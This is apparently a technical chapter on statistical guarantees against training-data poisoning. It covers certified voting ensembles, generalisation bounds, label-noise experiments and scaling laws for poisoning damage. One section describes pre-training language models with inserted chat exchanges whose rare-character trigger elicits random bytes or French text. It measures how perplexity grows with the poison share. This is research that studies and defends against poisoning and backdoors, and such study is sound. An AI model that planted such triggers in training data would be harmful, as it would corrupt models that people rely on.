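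The restriction limits how much the model can learn. In five runs with 150 comparisons, accuracy on new problems rose from 80.0% to 82.9% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and from 77.3% to 77.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion. In a separate comparison on the Llama model, five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning improved the score four times as much as 300 comparisons did. Each comparison takes 25 to 40 seconds on 16 GPUs because it requires a pass over the full training set. The main experiments measure accuracy and privacy leakage but do not include a poisoning attack.

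### From test inputs to the population

Certified accuracy describes only the test inputs. To extend it to the whole market, the office needs N test flats drawn independently from the clean distribution, with the training set and procedure already fixed. Call a flat's prediction a certified error if it is wrong or lacks a certificate for the chosen attack size. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − t,

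$$\text{certified error in the market}\le\text{certified error on the test set}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/t)}{2N}} .$$

With 10,000 test flats and t = 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. The training records may be dependent or corrupted, because the bound applies to one fixed training set. But the office must not use the test set to choose the procedure. If it tries 20 numbers of parts and keeps the one with the best certified error, it has to replace t with t/20, and the last term rises to 1.7 points.

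An attacker who reads the test set before poisoning the training data also breaks the independence. The office can allow for this by certifying twice the attack size. If the attacker made at most r insertions and deletions, every dataset within r changes of the original is within 2r changes of the poisoned one. A test prediction that is correct and certified for 2r changes to the poisoned data is therefore correct for every dataset within r changes of the original. The original data do not depend on the test set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the fraction of test predictions with this latter property. The resulting bound covers the poisoned dataset because it is within r changes of the original.

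With 3,000 parts, the vote is certified to classify half of the MNIST test digits correctly despite up to 509 insertions or deletions in the training data. If an attacker who had seen the 10,000 test digits had already made up to 254 such changes before the certificates were computed, the vote would still classify at least 48.8% of new digits correctly, with 95% confidence.

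## Comparing the bounds with measured robustness

Unlike a certificate, which describes one trained network, most risk bounds cover every network in a class. Experiments can show whether such a bound is small enough to be useful, whether it grows with corruption as measured error does, and whether it ranks competing methods correctly.

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing beyond what is known without any data, for example that the error rate is at most 100%. Most bounds calculated for example networks have been vacuous, partly because of large constants like Lederer's, but many kinds of bound would remain vacuous even with better constants.

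### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks on true labels and on random ones. The table gives their results without regularisation for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
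| CIFAR-10, true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

If a bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the class of networks, the images and their number, it has the same value for both CIFAR-10 rows. That value must be at least 90 percentage points, because the gap is that large with random labels. The bound is therefore at least 90 points with true labels too, although the gap there is only 14 points.

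This argument rules out useful bounds from the Rademacher complexity or VC dimension of the whole class. It also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss in the worst case, whatever the labels are. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that these learning algorithms generalise well without having a simple model class.

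Counting parameters gives a similar result. The CIFAR-10 network has 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images. The square root of their ratio is about 5.7, but a useful bound on an error rate must be below 1. Zhang and colleagues also show that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct examples with d features. The construction places the examples at different points on a line, puts one kink just before each point, and sets the slopes from left to right. For the rental data this takes 20,010 parameters, slightly fewer than the office's network has.

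The argument may not apply to bounds based on weight norms if fitting random labels requires larger weights. But ordinary weight decay did not stop the CIFAR-10 network from fitting every random label, although a different network, AlexNet, failed to converge with it. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) describe norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation. Other bounds contain constants that nobody can compute.

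### How some bounds avoid being vacuous

Recent bounds get below 100% by measuring the complexity of the trained model instead of the whole class. One way is to count the bits needed to store it. Fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − t, every model with a codeword of ℓ bits then satisfies

$$\text{error rate}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ell\ln2+\ln(1/t)}{2n}} .$$

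The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each model with failure probability $t\,2^{-\ell}$. The values of $2^{-\ell}$ over all codewords sum to at most 1, so the total failure probability is at most t.

With 50,000 images and t = 0.05, a network that compresses to 5,000 bits has a gap of at most 19 percentage points. Storing all 1.65 million parameters at 32 bits each gives a bound of 1,900%, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 100%. Compression also cannot produce a false guarantee for random labels, because a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must typically store about 166,000 bits, and at that length the bound is 107%.

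A model may also depend on only a few training examples. If 100 of the office's 10,000 flats determine the whole model, the sample-compression theorem that Bazinet and colleagues use implies that its error rate is at most 17 percentage points above its error rate on the other 9,900 flats.

PAC-Bayes bounds, a third approach, cover a random network drawn from a distribution Q. They grow with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data. With 50,000 images and a divergence of 1,000, the average gap is at most 10 percentage points.

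These guarantees normally apply to a compressed or randomised model, not to the network that developers intend to use. Bazinet and colleagues transfer them by comparing the two models on unlabelled data. If the original network f makes an error, either the simpler model h makes the same error or the two disagree, so

$$R(f)\le R(h)+P\big(f(X)\ne h(X)\big).$$

Suppose h has a certified error rate of 20% and disagrees with f on 3% of 10,000 new flats. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.2 percentage points for sampling error, so f's error rate is at most 24.2%. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and to the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, without changing how the original networks were trained.

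Such bounds can still be far from the measured error. For GPT-2 Small, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits, barely below the 15.62 bits of random guessing, while the measured loss is 7.37. With a smaller calibration set, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

The generalization gap is easier to bound when training learns a short prompt instead of the weights. For a 20-token prompt from a 50,000-token vocabulary, the bound is 33 percentage points with 1,000 examples, but it is vacuous with 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses priors that favour plausible prompts.

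*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) claims non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks. It divides the images into 200 regions and adds a term to the bound that depends on how many training images fall in each region. With the simplest partition, this term is 36.65 points for every network.

The bound cannot be right. Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on random labels to a training error of 4.8%, so the bound would limit its error on new randomly labelled images to 41.5%, but every classifier has an error rate of 99.9% on such labels. The proof sketch conditions on the trained model and then appears to treat the training examples as still independent of it, which would explain the contradiction.

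None of the valid bounds above was designed for poisoned data, but the code-length bound is easy to extend. It holds for every coded model on the original clean sample, and replacing a fraction ε of the examples changes each model's training error by at most ε. Adding ε to the bound therefore makes it hold even if the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. For example, if a 5,000-bit network has 10% error on 50,000 training images, 1% of them corrupted, its clean error rate is at most 29.6%. A non-vacuous bound under strong contamination is therefore possible if the network compresses well, although it doesn't cover inputs with a backdoor trigger.

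### Many wrong labels for each correct one

Networks that can memorise random labels can still learn when some labels are correct. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. They trained networks with standard methods and tested them on clean labels.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels that are correct | Test accuracy |
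|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 70% (top five guesses) |

In the MNIST experiment, 89.1% of the labels were wrong. Guessing would make 10% of them correct, so the labels were less than one percentage point better than chance. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, some networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than 90% of labels in a ten-class problem are wrong. The experiment was just within that limit.

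The label-flip identity also predicts how much data such training needs. With α random labels per clean label, the noisy excess risk is the clean excess risk divided by 1 + α. To keep a bound of order 1/√N unchanged, training therefore needs (1 + α)² times as many examples in total, or 1 + α times as many clean ones. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean digits for 90% accuracy at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, a fivefold increase compared with the predicted factor of 4.6. They describe the growth as slightly faster than linear.

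The theory predicts the growth in the data requirement well, but not the amount of data required. With MNIST's 60,000 digits and α = 100, the expression $(1+\alpha)\sqrt{V/N}$ is below 1 only if the VC dimension V is less than about 600, and the networks in the experiment have larger VC dimensions.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, test error rose steadily as they randomised more CIFAR-10 labels. They kept the total number of images fixed, so each wrong label replaced a correct one, and they trained until the network had fitted all the labels. Rolnick and colleagues repeated the same images with different labels, so no network could fit every label. Repeating images might have made their task easier, but in a check with 2,500 clean digits, accuracy was essentially the same when they used new images for the wrong labels.

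The type of noise also mattered. When errors favoured particular classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, MNIST accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. This fits Zhu and colleagues' condition that the correct label must remain the most common. On CIFAR-10, randomly labelled photographs from a different dataset did about half as much damage as mislabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, and randomly labelled images of pure noise did no noticeable damage.

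The contamination fraction ε does not distinguish between these cases. If the training set contains one image of pure noise for every clean photograph, ε is one half and guarantees against arbitrary contamination no longer hold, but the network's accuracy is unaffected.

### The volume of poisoned minima

Many settings of the weights fit clean data perfectly but still predict badly. Fan, Sandlund and Ko investigated why training rarely finds these settings in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025). They trained some networks on 6,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and others on the same images plus extra mislabelled ones. Both sets of networks fit the original images.

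They then measured the basin around each solution, the region where the loss on the original images stays below 0.1. They moved from the trained weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r to the basin's edge in each. In m dimensions, the estimated volume is proportional to the average of $r^m$.

The poisoned solutions usually had much smaller basins, and the difference was visible even when the extra mislabelled images amounted to only about 3% of the original set. Some CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning did not follow this pattern. Training on clean data may miss bad solutions because they occupy so little space.

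Basin volume is directly connected to PAC-Bayes bounds. If Q is the prior restricted to one basin, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of that basin. With 50,000 images, the bound on the gap is 10 points for a basin with $p=e^{-1000}$ and 32 points for one with $p=e^{-10,000}$. A smaller basin therefore has a weaker guarantee, if volume under the prior behaves like the volume in the experiment.

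The volume estimates are rough. With a million weights, shrinking every radius by 1% divides the volume by about $e^{10,000}$, and a single direction with an unusually large radius can dominate the average. The measurement also misses any part of the basin that a straight line from the centre cannot reach without leaving the basin.

A network with a small basin can still predict well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko found that solutions from larger, correctly labelled datasets also had small basins when measured on the smaller dataset, but predicted better. If the training data include the mislabelled images, the large clean basin may no longer have a low training loss, so its size does not protect the network.

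### Perplexity and the share of poison

Halder and colleagues measured how poisoning affects language models' predictions on ordinary text. They pre-trained transformers with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web documents and compared each poisoned model with a clean model with the same architecture, token budget and training schedule.

The poison consisted of chat exchanges inserted between clean documents. Each user message contained a rare character repeated ten times. The reply was random bytes in one set of runs and French text in the other. Training budgets ranged from 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model to 39.9 billion for the largest. Halder and colleagues' budget formula gives only about 20 billion for the largest model, so differences between that model and the others may partly reflect longer training.

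They measured damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and fitted a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}}-1\approx C\varepsilon^a .$$

The exponent a was generally not a whole number. It started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones. At the end of the planned training budget, both the exponent and the fitted intercept were higher in larger models.

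A fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models should give 2. Halder and colleagues prove this for a fixed poison distribution Q and a loss with a convergent power series near the clean optimum θ₀. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, and g the gradient of the poison loss at θ₀. At the new optimum the clean and poison gradients cancel, which gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g .$$

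The weights move a distance proportional to ε. The clean risk is flat at its minimum, so a small movement raises it in proportion to the square of that distance, and therefore to ε².

The rental example with squared loss behaves this way. Setting 1% of rents to 1,000 raises the clean excess risk to about 98, and setting 2% raises it to about 392. Ghosh and Jana's least-squares networks nearly follow the same law on the Doppler curve. The outliers were centred at 2, so a fraction ε of them should shift predictions by 2ε and add 4ε² to the squared error. On the scale of the earlier table, this predicts errors of 53, 173 and 373 at 10%, 20% and 30% contamination. The measured errors were 70, 201 and 410. Most of the difference is probably extra sampling error, because the difference grows almost in proportion to the variance that the outliers add.

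The theorem does not apply if training stops before reaching the minimum of the clean risk. The risk then has a slope, which adds a term proportional to ε. The sum of this linear term and the quadratic term can look like a fractional power over a limited range. For example, ε + 10ε² has an average exponent of 1.49 between ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.3, and stays within 15% of an exact power law over that range. A fractional fit alone is therefore weak evidence against a smooth model.

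### Heavy tails and two different exponents

Halder and colleagues also built a regression model whose fractional exponents can be calculated exactly. Each example informs only one of P coefficients, as a studio's record might only help predict studio rents. The example's weight U has a heavy tail, with $P(U>u)=u^{-q}$, so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. The method clips each example's contribution at a threshold τ, and the poisoned examples have labels shifted by an amount proportional to τ.

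Raising τ keeps more information from rare, heavy examples but lets each poisoned example do more damage. The best τ depends on the amount of data per coefficient.

Suppose first that the ratio of coefficients to examples stays fixed, so each coefficient has only a few examples. One poisoned record can then shift its coefficient by order τ, and the share of coefficients affected is of order ε. The excess risk has the form

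$$K\tau^{-q}+C\varepsilon\tau^2 ,$$

and the best τ is of order $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$, which gives damage of order $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

With ample data, every coefficient has many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison shifts each one by only about ετ, and the excess risk is of order

$$\big(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varepsilon\tau\big)^2 .$$

The best τ is now of order $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ and the damage is of order $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. The table compares the results for q = 3.

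| Model | Exponent | Value at q = 3 | Damage falls after a tenfold cut in poison by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, at its optimum | 2 | 2 | 100 times |
| Heavy-tailed, ample data | 2 − 2/q | 1.33 | 22 times |
| Heavy-tailed, fixed ratio | q/(q+2) | 0.6 | 4 times |

The order of the limits matters because even a tiny ε leaves some coefficients badly wrong when each has only a few examples. For q above about 1.24, scarce data make the model more sensitive to small amounts of poison. Simulations matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the measured exponent fell from 1 to 0.5 as the number of coefficients per example increased. Both formulas assume that τ is tuned to ε, which the office would not know.

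Halder and colleagues acknowledge that extending this model to language models is a hypothesis. They suggest that training time $T$ plays the role of τ. Training first learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply, then the flat ones. If the reciprocals of these curvatures have a heavy tail, longer training steadily recovers more of the clean signal but also lets the poison move the weights further. In their calculation, the unlearned clean signal shrinks like $T^{-\beta}$ and the poison's influence grows like $T^{\gamma}$. When the two effects balance, the damage is of order $\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$.

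The evidence for the heavy tail comes from a 168-million-parameter model trained on up to 3 billion tokens. The estimated tail exponent was about 0.33. With neutral values for the other constants in the formula, this implies a damage exponent of about 1.14.

Comparing that number to the experiments is a problem because the balance occurs at a training time that depends on ε, while the experiments used the same training time for every poison rate. At a fixed time, the local model predicts a sum of a term in ε and a term in ε². If both are positive, the exponent on a log-log plot must lie between 1 and 2. The model can therefore produce what look like the fractional exponents of the larger networks, but it doesn't explain the exponents below 1 in the smaller ones.

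### Why worst-case floors and measured curves differ

A minimax lower bound of order ε is compatible with a measured exponent of 2. The bound describes the worst combination of market and attack separately for each ε, and that combination can change with ε. An experiment usually fixes both and varies only the amount of poison.

In the earlier example of two markets that the adversary makes indistinguishable, the hidden flats rent for about 3,000 euros at ε = 1%, and the unavoidable error in the mean is 10 euros. At ε = 0.01%, the hidden flats in the worst market are even rarer and rent for about 21,000 euros, and the unavoidable error is 1 euro. The squared error falls by a factor of 100, in proportion to ε. If the market and the fakes had stayed the same, the squared error of the ordinary mean would have fallen by a factor of about 10,000.

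Halder and colleagues' solvable model lies between these cases because its poison gets stronger as τ rises. With ample data and q = 2, the model's exponent is 1, the same as in the minimax lower bound for noise with finite variance.

Measured error below the lower bound is not evidence against the theorem, because the attack may have been weak, like the images of pure noise in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment. Measured error above an upper bound would be evidence of a mistake, either in the proof or in the assumption that the data meet its conditions. But most upper bounds for networks are too large for this test to be informative.

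### Ranking networks and losses

Even a loose bound could help the office choose a method if methods with smaller bounds also had smaller errors. Bounds based on parameter count don't meet this condition. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments without regularisation, a convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters reached 85.75% test accuracy, and a fully connected network with 1.74 million reached 52.39%. Both fit all the training labels, so such a bound gives them nearly the same guarantee.

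With noisy labels, capacity bounds can even rank networks in the reverse order of their measured accuracy. At 100 random labels per clean MNIST digit, a perceptron, the simplest network that Rolnick and colleagues tested, reached about 40% accuracy, compared with 91% for a convolutional network. Capacity bounds favour the perceptron, but they leave out approximation error, which is large for a model that cannot represent the digits well. However, more capacity does not always help under corruption, since Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on poisoned data eventually fell as width increased.

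Than and Phan's bound ranks networks by training error alone when the partition is the same. The vision transformer with the smallest bound has a test error of 20.3%, while the lowest test error on their list is 11.8%. They report a correlation of 0.986 between test error and a quantity that combines the errors in each region, but they compute that quantity from errors on the ImageNet validation set. For all six networks they list, it is between 10 and 12 times the test error, so the correlation is high mostly because both numbers measure the same errors.

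The Lipschitz bounds do little to predict which regression loss will be more robust. They predict that Huber's and Tukey's losses will perform equally well, but Huber's did far better in Shen and colleagues' simulations, and Tukey's did better on Ghosh and Jana's contaminated data. The outcome depends on whether training gets stuck and on how far the outliers lie from the clean data, neither of which the Lipschitz constant measures.

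The theory matches experiments better when label errors are random. It predicts that absolute error is more robust than cross-entropy, and absolute error did perform better in Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry's experiments with noisy labels. But it reached only 53% accuracy with 60% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, whereas Rolnick and colleagues reached 85% with 82% of the labels wrong, without using a robust loss. Rolnick and colleagues had more than twice as many clean labels, a much deeper network and a learning rate tuned to each noise level. The choice of loss seems to matter most when clean labels are scarce and the network can memorise the wrong ones.

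Human label errors are a harder test because annotators confuse some classes more than others, while the guarantee for symmetric losses assumes evenly spread mistakes. Zhu and colleagues got strong results on human-labelled photographs with cross-entropy, even though the theory of random label flips favours symmetric losses, but their results also depended on pretrained features. A fair test of the losses would use the same features, network and tuning effort for each.
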